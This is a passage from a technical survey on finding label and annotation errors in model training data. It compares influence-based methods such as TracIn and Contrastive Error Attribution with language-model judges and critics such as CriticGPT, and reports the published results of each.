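The detector separates errors from clean instances equally well in every row, with an AUC of 0.70, but its AP depends on the base rate, b. DONKII computed AP with scikit-learn's `average_precision_score`, which weights the precision at each threshold by the increase in recall. This detector has only two levels of suspicion, so its AP is 0.6 × precision + 0.4 × b, which is 0.62 at a base rate of 46% and 0.10 at 5%. The best AP on the Alpaca test was 0.55, so this example detector is, if anything, stronger than the real ones.

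A detector with 14% precision can still save time when errors are rare. At a base rate of 5%, the team checks about seven flagged instances for every error it finds, compared with 20 if it checks at random. At the near-balanced test's base rate of 46%, the detector only reduces the work from 2.2 checks per error to 1.4. The test therefore overstates the precision a detector would have when errors are rare, but understates how much checking it could save.

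AP depends on the base rate of errors, so values from different datasets can't be compared directly. The 0.25 that Klie and colleagues report for the averaging method on film reviews is about 12 times the base rate of 2%. The best result on Alpaca, 0.55, is 1.2 times its base rate. These ratios exaggerate the difference, because even a perfect ranking of the Alpaca instances would reach only about 2.2 times the base rate, but the film-review result is still clearly stronger.

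The table row that applies depends on where the data came from. In eight of the nine datasets that Klie and colleagues used, between 2% and 12% of the labels were wrong. Model-written data can have a much higher error rate, as the check of 200 Self-Instruct instances showed. In *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025), a language model checked 40 randomly chosen answers from a synthetic training set and found clearly false claims in 11, or 28%. Counting less certain errors raised the share to 40%. Nobody checked these verdicts by hand, and the sample is so small that the true rate could be from 16% to 55%. DONKII's proportions are plausible for data like this.

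The calculation assumes that the detector still catches 60% of errors and flags 20% of clean instances when the base rate changes. In practice, a detector may catch a smaller share of errors when they are rarer, because the mistakes that remain after careful cleaning are probably the ones that look most like correct answers.

### Newer models and longer outputs

The published DONKII results cover only fairly short outputs and T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters, which are small and old by 2026 standards. More recent studies have tested related signals on newer models, but in different settings.

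The closest study is *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (Gan, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which corrupted instruction data for 12 tasks by shuffling the labels, mismatching the content or changing only the format of the answers. It then tried to detect the corrupted data with two Qwen3.5 models and Mistral-7B. Its scores come from training gradients and apply to groups of instances with the same instruction, so the test resembles whole-task scoring more than the ranking of single instances. The best score had an AUC of 0.79 on the smallest model, but this combined "near-perfect format detection with near-chance semantic detection". An overall score across error types can therefore be fairly high even when a detector finds wrong answers little better than chance. On a dataset with naturally occurring errors, some of the study's other measures separated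 good groups from bad ones perfectly, but only by tracking the length of the answers.

Token probabilities may also fail to reflect information in a model's internal activations. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), researchers inserted errors into material that small Llama and Qwen models processed. A probe (a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations) detected the errors with an AUC of about 0.98 or more, while the best signal that didn't use these activations reached only 0.57 to 0.69. Planting the errors probably made them easier for the probe to detect, and the test did not involve training data.

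Averaging the loss over a long text can hide a mistake almost completely. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that a model can make a confident mistake on a long input while its average loss on that input is arbitrarily close to zero.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) tested how well Mistral-7B's confidence in its own answers predicted whether they were wrong. Averaging confidence over all tokens gave an AUC of 0.67 on trivia questions but 0.41 on mathematics, which is worse than chance. On mathematics, using only the least confident token gave 0.48, and using the least confident token within the final answer gave 0.78. These figures may not carry over to answers that someone else wrote and the model then trained on. An error detector could still restrict scoring to the final answer for sums and short factual questions, where the decisive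 tokens are easy to locate, but this is harder for essays because any sentence might contain the mistake.

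## Tracing a model's mistakes back to training examples

When a trained model makes a mistake, a team can use that mistake to search the training data. If a news summariser keeps writing "China" where the article has "England", some of its training summaries probably contain the same swap. Most of these methods require at least one observed mistake, while token-probability scores do not. But because the search has a specific target, it should be less likely to flag answers that are merely unusual.

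### Influence

Influence is an estimate of how much a training instance changed the model's behaviour on some other example. The direct way to measure it is to remove the instance, retrain the model and compare the loss on that example. Doing this for each of Alpaca's 52,000 instances would take almost 18 years at three hours per run.

Influence functions, a method from robust statistics, estimate the result without retraining. Let z be a training instance and q the example of interest, known as the query. The gradient ∇ℓ(z) lists, for every weight in the model, how fast the loss on z changes as that weight increases. Then

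influence(z, q) = ∇ℓ(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

A positive value means that training on z lowered the loss on q. If q is a wrong answer that the model wrote, the instances with the highest values are the suspected annotation errors. Some papers, including the review *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025), use the opposite sign, so a positive value there means that training on z raised the loss on q.

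H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. The formula needs it because, once z was removed, training on the other instances would move the weights to a new minimum of the loss. The table has one row and one column per weight, so a model with 220 million parameters would need about 48 quadrillion entries. Approximations avoid building it, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of neural networks.

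### TracIn

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) avoids the Hessian by following the training run. A gradient descent step on z changes the weights by −η∇ℓ(z), where η is the learning rate. If the step is small, the loss on q falls by about η times the dot product of the loss gradients for z and q. Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradients are (0.6, −0.2) for z and (0.5, 0.1) for q. Their dot product is 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the step lowers the loss on q by about 0.028.

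Adding up these products over every step that used z would require replaying the whole run. Their method, TracIn, uses the saved checkpoints w₁ to w_k instead:

TracIn(z, q) = Σ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z) · ∇ℓ(wᵢ, q).

TracIn also handles duplicates better than leave-one-out influence does. If the data contains several copies of an instance, removing one hardly changes the model, so its leave-one-out influence is close to zero even if the copies together caused the mistake. TracIn scores each copy by the training steps that used it. This matters for converted datasets such as P3, where a wrong label from the original data recurs under several prompts.

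Storing the gradients of all Alpaca instances for a 220-million-parameter model would still take about 46 terabytes at a single checkpoint. Practical versions of the method compress the gradients or use only some of the model's layers.

### Self-influence

An instance can also serve as its own query. The product of a gradient with itself is its squared length, so this self-influence is

Σ ηᵢ ‖∇ℓ(wᵢ, z)‖².

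Self-influence measures how much training on an example affects the model's prediction for that same example. We can compute it without an observed mistake and use it to rank a whole dataset, like any other error score. A wrong label tends to score high because the rest of the data gives it little support, so the model has to learn it mostly from that one example.

Pruthi and colleagues tested self-influence ranking on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They changed 10% of the labels, each to the wrong class to which a model trained on correct data gave the highest probability. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, so at least 40% of those images were mislabeled. For the two methods they compared it with, one of them influence functions, the first 20% contained less than half of the wrong labels.

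*Make Every Example Count* (2023) reports that self-influence stayed stable across training settings on language tasks, whereas influence between different examples did not. The paper still advises caution in applying results to models of a different capacity.

For free text, self-influence shares some of the weaknesses of token probabilities. At each position, training produces an error signal equal to the model's probabilities minus the correct ones, which are 1 for the dataset's token and 0 for all others. For the wrong digit in the earlier example, with a probability of 0.05 and a rival at 0.85, the squared length of this signal is about 0.95² + 0.85² ≈ 1.63. A freely worded but correct token, with a probability of 0.6 and a rival at 0.3, gives 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. Squaring makes the digit stand out more, but the ten tokens of the correct answer still total 2.5, more than the 1.74 for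 the whole answer with the wrong digit. This calculation ignores everything in the gradient except the error signal and treats the positions as unrelated, so real scores could differ.

### Contrastive Error Attribution

Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, developed a method for generated text that starts from observed mistakes and their corrections. It has four steps:

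1. Collect between 5 and 20 wrong outputs of the trained model, and have a person correct each one with as few changes as possible.
2. Take an early checkpoint and train it for three to five small steps on the corrected outputs. Separately, train the same checkpoint for as many steps on the wrong outputs.
3. Compute the loss of every training instance under both resulting models, and subtract the second loss from the first.
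4. Train a classifier to tell the 500 instances with the highest differences from the 500 with the lowest, and use it to rank the whole dataset.

The score in the third step is

score(z) = ℓ(z; corrected model) − ℓ(z; wrong model).

Suppose a training summary with the England–China swap has a loss of 2.1 under the corrected model and 1.8 under the other. Its score is 0.3, because correcting the mistake made this summary harder to predict. An unrelated summary might have losses of 1.50 and 1.49, for a score of 0.01. The method is also faster than TracIn because it doesn't need a separate gradient for each training instance.

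The classifier is useful because individual scores are noisy. It can learn what the top-scoring instances have in common and find similar ones that scored lower. For the Wales–Scotland swap described below, it raised the result from about 69 to 90. But it needs enough errors to learn from. If a dataset has only 50 instances of some fault, at least 450 of the 500 examples given to the classifier as errors won't have that fault.

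### Why text needs the contrast

With only two labels, anything that makes the wrong label less likely makes the right one more likely. If the model gives the wrong label a probability of p, the gradients of the two losses point in exactly opposite directions:

∇ℓ(right) = −(p / (1 − p)) × ∇ℓ(wrong).

Subtracting the influence on the right label therefore only multiplies the influence on the wrong label by 1/(1 − p). For a single query, this factor is the same for every training instance, so the ranking does not change.

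A correct training summary about football can make both "England have reached the quarter-finals" and "China have reached the quarter-finals" more likely, because the two sentences share almost all their tokens. Suppose it raises the log-probability of the wrong summary by 0.30 and that of the right one by 0.31, while a training summary with the names swapped raises the wrong one by 0.25 and the right one by 0.05. Ranking by influence on the wrong summary alone puts the correct training summary first. Subtracting the influence on the right summary gives the correct training summary a score of −0.01 and the swapped one 0.20.

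For the same reason, the corrections should be minimal. If a person rewrote the whole sentence, the difference would include the new wording and might lead to training examples that only share its style.

### Planted swaps

Ladhak and colleagues first tested the method on XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. They chose four pairs of places. In half of the cases where an article and its summary both mentioned the first place in a pair, they replaced it in the summary with the second. They then trained BART, a language model often used for summaries, and gave the method five wrong summaries for each pair. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to average precision, in percent. BM25 is the keyword search that DONKII's team used to pair Alpaca instances.

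| Swap | Share of the data | BM25 | TracIn | Contrastive Error Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England to China | 1.2 | 31.7 | 5.7 | 94.1 |
| Wales to Scotland | 0.9 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 90.3 |
| Australia to France | 0.4 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 91.7 |
| London to Belfast | 0.6 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 96.4 |

The contrast accounts for most of the gain. In the London–Belfast test, dropping the classifier lowered the score from 96 to 86, and dropping the contrast as well lowered it to 18. Adding both to TracIn raised its score from 2 to 87.

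The method also worked late in training. For the England–China swap, without the classifier, it scored 86 with an early checkpoint and 77 with the checkpoint from the last of ten epochs. The model had presumably memorised many of the swaps by then, but the small training steps still changed their losses in a recognisable way.

These swaps make the test about as easy as it can be, because the fault is one repeated substitution and the corrections exactly reverse it. The results show that the method can find a narrow, repeated error, but provide little evidence that it can find mixed errors in the same dataset.

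### Natural errors and retraining

The second test used summaries from the *New York Times* archive and looked for names of people who do not appear in the article. Many of the archive's summaries name the reviewer of a play or restaurant, although the article does not. A model trained on these summaries learns to name a reviewer too, and has to guess. For one review by Peter Marks, the original model named Ben Brantley as the reviewer.

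With 20 corrected summaries, Contrastive Error Attribution reached 44.7 on the same measure. Random order scored 17.8, and no other method exceeded 22. Name-recognition software marked the errors but missed some unusual ones, so the true figure may be somewhat higher. The team then removed the highest-ranked instances and retrained the model.

| Method of choosing what to remove | Instances removed | Summaries with invented names | ROUGE-L |
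|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.1% | 44.5 |
| TracIn | 50,000 | 17.9% | 41.2 |
| BM25 | 50,000 | 14.8% | 43.7 |
| Contrastive Error Attribution | 20,000 | 11.9% | 43.8 |
| Contrastive Error Attribution | 50,000 | 5.2% | 42.5 |
| Name-recognition software | 23,000 | 7.1% | 44.9 |

The drop from 18.1% to 5.2% is large, but it required removing 50,000 instances. The software had marked only about 23,000 instances as errors, so more than half of those removed had no error it could detect. Word overlap with the reference summaries also fell by two points. Part of that decline may be harmless, since the references name reviewers. After cleaning, the model began its summary of the same play with "Review of" and named no reviewer.

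The third test used E2E, a dataset of restaurant descriptions written from lists of facts, such as the price range and the area. Some descriptions leave out a fact or add one. Hand-written rules from earlier work marked about half of the instances as faulty. Contrastive Error Attribution scored 71.6, against 65.8 for TracIn and 50.5 for random order. Removing as many instances as the rules had marked and retraining the model cut its semantic error rate from 6.1 to 2.8 with Contrastive Error Attribution, 5.1 with TracIn, and 1.4 with the rules. The rules came from a manual analysis of hundreds of samples, while Contrastive Error Attribution needed only five corrected descriptions.

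These searches find only the kinds of error that someone has already seen in the model's output. Each of the four place swaps needed its own set of wrong summaries, and five England–China examples would help little with London and Belfast. An instruction dataset covers thousands of tasks, so people would have to notice and correct many kinds of mistake. The Alpaca answer that gives the mean of five numbers as 6.4 may share no pattern with any other error, and the model may never repeat it. Ladhak and colleagues also warn that a model can make mistakes that no faulty instance caused. For such a mistake, the search will still return its 500 highest-scoring instances, and they may all be correct.

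### Failures on large language models

Later studies question whether influence estimates work on larger models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, mixed harmful instructions and answers into harmless Alpaca instances, trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the mixture, and traced new harmful answers back to the data. With Llama 2, when half of the instances were harmful, a method based on gradient products ranked a harmful instance first for 95% of the answers. This rate fell to 29% when 25% of the instances were harmful, and to 0.1% when 8% were, below the 8% expected by chance. The rates for two methods that approximate the Hessian fell to 0.3% and 7.3%. The paper attributes the failures to approximation errors, uncertain convergence and, more fundamentally, the fact that a model's weights can change without changing its behaviour.

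Simply comparing the model's internal activations for the two texts did much better, with at least 96% correct in every mixture. But harmful requests resemble one another in subject, while a wrong answer to a sum looks much like a right one. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the same group later tested this kind of comparison on photographs with 20% wrong labels. The comparison scored 0.22 for area under the precision-recall curve, barely above the 0.20 for random order.

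The 2026 paper also has the test closest to instruction data. The group trained Qwen3-8B on science questions whose outputs contain an explanation and an answer, after giving some instances a wrong answer and others a mismatched explanation. They varied which part of the query's output the influence score measured. Scores based on the answer token found the wrong answers with an area of 0.64 to 0.94, depending on the method, while scores based on the explanation's loss reached only 0.11 to 0.13. The order reversed for mismatched explanations. With simple gradient products, the explanation's loss reached 0.60 and the answer's margin over its strongest alternative reached 0.24. Loss over the whole output also found faulty explanations more easily than wrong answers, because the answer is only a small part of the output and averaging hides its errors, much as it does in perplexity.

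Facts seem especially hard to trace. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small language models, one on a full collection of text and the other on the same text without the sentences that supported a particular fact or grammatical pattern. They kept the cases that only the first model learned and traced them using the contrast from Ladhak and colleagues. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the pattern. For facts, at most 35% mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France. For the model trained on Wikipedia, two thirds of the top sentences mentioned only one part. A search for the source of a false statement could therefore return many correct examples about the same person or place. These experiments were on pretraining, and the results may differ for fine-tuning.

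The contrast was essential for two of the four grammatical patterns. For the other two patterns and for facts, influence on the correct sentence alone gave much the same ranking.

Influence functions have also worked on large models. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) flipped 4% to 7% of the choices in preference data to favour long or flattering answers. Influence scores from Llama-3-8B found the flipped choices better than GPT-4o did. Of 100 instances flagged in the original data, people judged 47 to be mislabelled. Each choice has only two possible labels, so the alternative to compare against is already known. The method also needed a set of queries built for each bias, such as 2,629 comparisons in which the better answer was short.

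Even a correct estimate of influence does not guarantee a useful repair. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes recent findings that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the actual effect of removing or reweighting data. Retraining the model, as Ladhak and colleagues did, is a more convincing check.

### Choosing and combining layers

Some of the failures may come from how researchers combine scores. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, point out that the tests on Llama 2 and Mistral averaged influence over all layers. In their own experiments, they planted errors in eight language-understanding datasets and computed each training instance's influence on a validation set, layer by layer. They then removed the 30% with the lowest influence and retrained.

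Earlier work had recommended the first layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers. Vitel and Chhabra found that early and middle attention layers usually worked better in the larger models. The output layer was generally the worst. On Mistral 7B, the best layers gave 10% to 15% higher accuracy than the worst.

Averaging lets opposite scores cancel and a few very large ones dominate. In the voting method, each layer and validation instance gives k votes to the training instance with the lowest influence, k − 1 to the next, and so on down to zero. Only validation instances that the model gets right can vote. On Mistral, voting improved TracIn on most datasets and moved its output-layer version from twelfth place to joint first. The best layer therefore depends on how the scores are combined. On Llama-3.2 1B, no combination of layer and method beat random removal under averaging, although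 the removed instances included many of the planted errors.

To compare detectors without retraining each time, they propose the noise detection rate:

noise detection rate = planted errors among the removed instances / all planted errors.

This rate is recall at a fixed share of the data, here 30%. Its rank correlation with accuracy after retraining was between 0.4 and 0.7 with averaging, and reached 0.8 to 0.9 with voting for TracIn and a related method on Mistral. The rate is a reasonable first filter for comparing methods on a test set, but a team can't compute it on data whose errors aren't already marked.

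### The label-swap audit

Most gradient scores fade once the model has memorised the errors, because gradients shrink along with the loss. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, get around this by discarding the gradient's size and keeping its pattern. For an instance with label y and gradient g, they compute

q(y) = |g| / (sum of the entries of |g|),

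which gives the share of the requested change that falls on each weight. They average these patterns over all instances with the same label to get a typical pattern for each class.

Suppose a photograph of a cat has the label "dog". Its gradient pattern combines the activations of a cat with the error signal of the label "dog", so it fits the typical dog pattern badly. Fit is a pattern's similarity to its label's class minus its similarity to the closest other class. The audit finds the class whose typical pattern is closest, say "cat", recomputes the gradient with that label, and flags the photograph if the new pattern fits "cat" better than the old one fitted "dog". The comparison doesn't need a threshold, clean data or saved checkpoints.

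On a version of CIFAR-10 in which 40% of the human labels were wrong, the models had memorised at least 99% of the errors by the end of training. The gradient patterns still separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96, while loss, gradient size and self-influence from the final model reached only 0.73 to 0.76. But a team that trains its own model may not need this gradient audit, because plain loss after the second epoch had an AUC of 0.98 on the same data, and TracIn over five checkpoints had 0.93 to 0.95. The audit is most useful to someone who receives a finished model and its training data without the earlier checkpoints.

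It was much weaker on text, even with fixed classes. Its AUC averaged 0.72 across nine combinations of language model and classification dataset. The other scores from the final model averaged between 0.53 and 0.58, and TracIn over the checkpoints averaged 0.76.

The audit can't be applied directly to free text because it relies on classes. It needs many instances with the same label to compute a typical pattern, about 50 per class on a dataset with 100 classes, but most free-text outputs occur only once. It also needs a short list of other labels to try, which doesn't exist for an essay or a recipe. A second model's answer could differ from the dataset's in wording and length as well as content, so a better fit would not show that the original was wrong.

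Some converted tasks have fixed answers, such as "yes" and "no" or the options A to D, and a team could audit each of these tasks separately. The method might find scattered wrong labels in them. Errors from a faulty conversion script are harder to find, because if most of the "yes" outputs in a task should be "no", the typical pattern for "yes" will come mainly from the errors.

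## Using language models as judges and critics of training data

Token probabilities and gradients give an error score but no reason for it. A language model can instead read an instance and write whether it is wrong, much as a human annotator would. A model used as a judge rates the instance, and one used as a critic describes what is wrong with it. Neither needs to train on the dataset, so neither memorises the dataset's errors unless the dataset was already in its training data. Both also read the instruction and the input, so they can notice a missing article or stray text that a score computed on the output may not reflect. However, their verdicts are also generated text and can be as wrong as the answers they assess.

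### Ratings, critiques and fresh answers

A numeric rating is the simplest kind of verdict. In *DKL*, Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026) used one to clean two sets of test questions about IBM technical manuals. Llama 3.1 70B gave each question-answer pair up to 3 points for accuracy, 2 for relevance, 2 for clarity and 3 for usefulness, and the team dropped every pair that scored below the maximum of 10. In one dropped pair, the question is about the status, memory and CPU usage of a program, and the answer gives "Not specified" for the last two. The prompt contained the question and the answer but not the manual, so the model could judge accuracy only from what it had learned in training.

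Ratings are easy to sort, but a total may not show why an answer scored low. A false but otherwise perfect answer gets 7 points, the same as a correct answer that the model rates as useless. Ranking by the accuracy points alone is therefore better for finding errors.

Written critiques are more specific. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic at OpenAI that attaches each comment to a quoted passage of the answer. In one example, a function should open files only inside the folder "/safedir", but the code only checks that the file's path starts with those characters, so a folder called "/safedir2" would also pass. The critic quoted the line containing the check and described the weakness, so a reviewer could go straight to it.

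The third option is to have a model answer the question again and compare the results. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *ROBUSTFT*, combine this with a repair step:

1. **Detection:** The model answers each question directly, then again after several rounds of reasoning and reflection. A checker compares both answers with the one in the dataset and marks the instance as suspect if they are inconsistent.
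2. **Relabelling:** For each suspect instance, the model writes another answer with similar, apparently clean instances in its prompt. A reviewing step merges this answer with the reasoned one to produce a replacement.
3. **Filtering:** The method ranks the replacements by the model's confidence and keeps the more confident half.

Luo and colleagues measure confidence by applying the training-loss formula to the answer written at the relabelling step, so a low loss counts as high confidence. They call the result entropy, but it covers only the tokens that the model generated. The filter can't remove an error that the model is confident about. They also describe the answers as coming from several experts, but the method uses no outside model, so the answers may share the same mistakes.

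Comparing the dataset's answer with a fresh one works best when there is one short right answer. Two good stories for the same instruction will differ, so the checker still has to judge whether each is acceptable, which was the original problem. Even with fixed answers, the method can flag many correct instances that are too hard for the model. Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. If it flagged every instance where its answer differed from the dataset's, it would flag about 35% of correct instances of that difficulty. If 5% of the data had errors, at most 13% of the flagged instances would contain one.

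Luo and colleagues tested the method with noise planted in 30%, 50% and 70% of the training data, rates at which false alarms matter less. With Llama 3.1 8B, it beat ordinary fine-tuning in all 15 combinations of dataset and noise rate, but that result reflects the whole procedure and doesn't show how many errors the checker found. They also compared it with SelfSelect, a simpler baseline in which the model itself chooses the instances to keep. In their table, SelfSelect did better than ordinary fine-tuning in 9 of the 15 combinations, but worse than the model without fine-tuning in 14. The table therefore doesn't support their claim that SelfSelect did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, from which they conclude that models can't identify noise effectively.

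### Bugs inserted by contractors and bugs found naturally

The OpenAI study is the most detailed test of a trained critic. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. The team also asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, but did not strictly enforce this. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code. The team trained a reward model to predict their overall ratings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic, CriticGPT, to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

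Inserting bugs gave the raters something definite to look for. They agreed more often on whether a critique mentioned a known bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints. The team tested the critics on the inserted bugs and on naturally occurring ones.

| | Inserted bugs | Detected bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Contractors added them to ChatGPT's code | ChatGPT made them, and a person noticed them during ordinary rating |
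| Difficulty for people | Harder | Easier |
| Severity | Higher on average | Lower on average |
| Main weakness as a test | They differ from the errors that models make | They exclude errors that nobody noticed |

In the earlier comparisons of random and human label errors, the planted errors were easier to find. Here they were harder for people to find, because the contractors had tried to hide them. Testing a detector on planted errors can therefore make it look better or worse than it is.

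Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, but preferred CriticGPT's critiques only 63% of the time on detected bugs. Part of this gap may come from the training data, most of which contained inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues report that CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT also caught more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and took about 50 minutes per task. The team attributes the reviewers' lower score mainly to their shorter reviews, then to unfamiliar software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. The result applies to the contractors OpenAI used for rating, and the team expects some people could outperform the models.

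A written critique can also find errors that a single score misses. The team trained separate classifiers to estimate the probability that someone had tampered with the code. On the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

### Errors caught and errors invented

A critique with more comments is more likely to mention the real bug, and also more likely to include an invented one. The critique of the "/safedir" function, for example, goes on to object that the code opens files only for reading, which the instruction doesn't forbid. OpenAI's team adjusted this trade-off without retraining the critic. For each answer, they generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

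reward model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages.

Suppose a critique with two quoted passages has a reward score of 1.0 and one with five has 0.7. With a length modifier of 0.05, the totals are 1.10 and 0.95, so the short critique wins. With a modifier of 0.2, they are 1.4 and 1.7, so the long one wins.

McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between finding real errors and inventing false ones would produce the best training data. For cleaning a dataset, the best balance depends on what happens to the flagged instances. If a person checks them, an invented error wastes a few minutes. But if software deletes them all, each invented error removes a good instance, so a shorter, more cautious critique is safer.

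Contractors received a critique from CriticGPT as a draft and could remove, edit or add comments. They often removed comments and less often added any. The resulting critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and included fewer invented or trivial ones, though still more of these than people produced without help.

In one experiment on hard programming problems, critiques from an early model did not significantly help contractors decide which of two solutions was correct. The contractors had to decide within 20 minutes, without running the code. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve these problems, whereas the critic had only one attempt at each critique. Critics could have the same difficulty with an instruction dataset whose answers are at the limit of what the model that wrote them can do.

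### Answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless"

The team also ran CriticGPT on real training data, using a large part of the ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". Most of these answers were not code, although CriticGPT had been trained to review code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second reviewer gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the answers first rated flawless.

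The two percentages are hard to compare because the groups differed in two ways. The critic had selected the answers behind the 24%, so they were probably worse to begin with. Their reviewers had also read the critique, which may have helped them notice a fault they would otherwise have missed, or led them to mark an answer down for a minor or imaginary one. Another group could rate the flagged answers without seeing the critiques. If they also rated about 24% poorly, selection would explain the difference, but if they rated about 6% poorly, the critiques must have changed the reviewers' judgements.

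The 24% doesn't apply to the whole dataset either. It applies to the answers the critic flagged, and McAleese and colleagues do not report what share of the answers that was. If the critic flagged 10% of the flawless answers, the confirmed problems would make up 2.4% of them. They would exceed 6% only if it flagged more than a quarter.

The figures are more useful for planning a reviewer's time. A reviewer reads about four flagged answers for each confirmed problem with the critic, compared with about 17 answers without it. The team could improve on this by starting with the answers whose critiques had the highest reward scores, which raised the chance of finding a real problem and reduced the rate of invented ones. The reward model's score for a critique then works as an error score for the instance.

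### How judges compare with human marks

In 2024, general-purpose models were poor at finding errors in model-written text. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReaLMistake, a benchmark of 900 answers from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B that experts had marked as right or wrong. The tasks were to write mathematics problems to a specification, check claims against evidence, and decide whether a question is answerable. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus missed most of the errors, and all 12 models tested did much worse than people. The models' explanations were unreliable, and combining several models did not help. These models are now several generations old, so their low recall is weak evidence about current ones.

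More recent measurements are better but cover different kinds of fault. To test their rating filter, Bhushan and colleagues had three experts examine 100 of the question-answer pairs. The experts marked 24 as ill-formed, meaning vague, incomplete or impossible to understand without the surrounding text. The filter had removed 17 of these (about 71%), but with so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 85%. The test also doesn't show whether the filter would remove pairs whose answers are clear and complete but false.

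The filter's false alarms are harder to assess, because the team doesn't report how many good pairs the filter removed. The full sets allow a rough estimate. The filter removed 112 of 425 pairs from one and 715 of 2,269 from the other. At the same rates, it would have removed about 29 of the 100 pairs the experts examined, 50 from each set. About 12 of these would have been good pairs, which is 16% of all the good ones. Only about 59% of the removals would have been justified, even though ill-formed pairs weren't rare, making up roughly a quarter of the total.

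Marking the exact words that contain an error is a stricter test. *LLMs as Span Annotators* judged 49.5% of 216 marks from six models correct, in a check that hid which model had made each one. Models that reason at length before answering did better, at 56.4%. The paper's figure for crowdworkers' marks was 45.3%, but it isn't directly comparable because half of the models' marks came from a propaganda-detection task that the human sample didn't include.

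The models' correct marks also overlapped little with the human ones. Measured in characters, the overlap was 24% when the error category had to match and 51% when it didn't. People and models often marked different errors, which is a reason to use both. The models' mistakes included marking a rounded number as misleading and reporting wind-speed data as missing when it was present. Asking Llama 3.3 to reason step by step made it too lenient, reducing its marks per text from 2.4 to 0.8. Its reasoning often concluded that a real error shouldn't be marked.

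Models are much cheaper than crowdworkers. In the same study, crowdworkers cost about $500 per 1,000 texts, while OpenAI's o3-mini cost $3.60. At those rates, checking Alpaca's 52,000 instances would cost about $26,000 with crowdworkers and $190 with o3-mini.

### Human-found and model-found errors in EVADE

Errors are hardest to judge when several answers are acceptable. The VariErr data is useful here because a label counts as an error only if the people who chose it later reject their own explanations. In EVADE, Zuo and colleagues used language models instead of people to write and judge the explanations. Four models wrote explanations for each of the three possible labels, then gave every explanation a validity score from 0 to 1. A label counts as an error if all its explanations score below a threshold.

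The team also ranked labels by their average validity score and compared the ranking with the errors that humans found. The context in which Llama 3.3 70B scored the explanations made a large difference.

| Ranking | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 |
| Average probability over training, as in *Dataset Cartography* | 22.8 |
| Llama 70B, one explanation at a time | 18.4 |
| Llama 70B, with all of its own explanations in view | 22.6 |
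| Llama 70B, with the explanations of all four models in view | 26.8 |

Only Llama 70B beat the training-based score, and only in the last setting. It gave explanations an average validity of 0.85 when it read them one at a time, but 0.64 when it could compare them with those of all four models. An explanation read alone seems to look more convincing than it should. A judge of instruction data might also benefit from seeing a few alternative answers, but this would need testing for each model because the two smaller models did worse with more context.

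Zuo and colleagues then compared the effect of removing human-found and model-found errors from the original annotations. They trained classifiers to predict how 100 crowdworkers had divided their labels for other sentence pairs. With BERT, a small language model, removing human-found errors lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, from 0.584 to 0.550. Removing model-found errors raised it to between 0.586 and 0.642. However, in all 12 settings, the predicted distributions were slightly further from the crowdworkers' than with no removal. The higher F1 also doesn't show that the models found more genuine errors. Many crowdworkers may have chosen a label that its annotator withdrew, so removing it could make their votes harder to predict.

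### Steering reviewers to likely errors

A model judge can save reviewers time even when they make the final decisions. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* tests this on two datasets of English sentences paired with logical formulas. A model reads each pair and gives one of three verdicts: the formula is correct, the formula is incorrect, or the case is uncertain or ambiguous. It also writes a replacement for any formula it does not judge correct. Reviewers then check the uncertain cases first, the formulas judged incorrect next, and those judged correct last.

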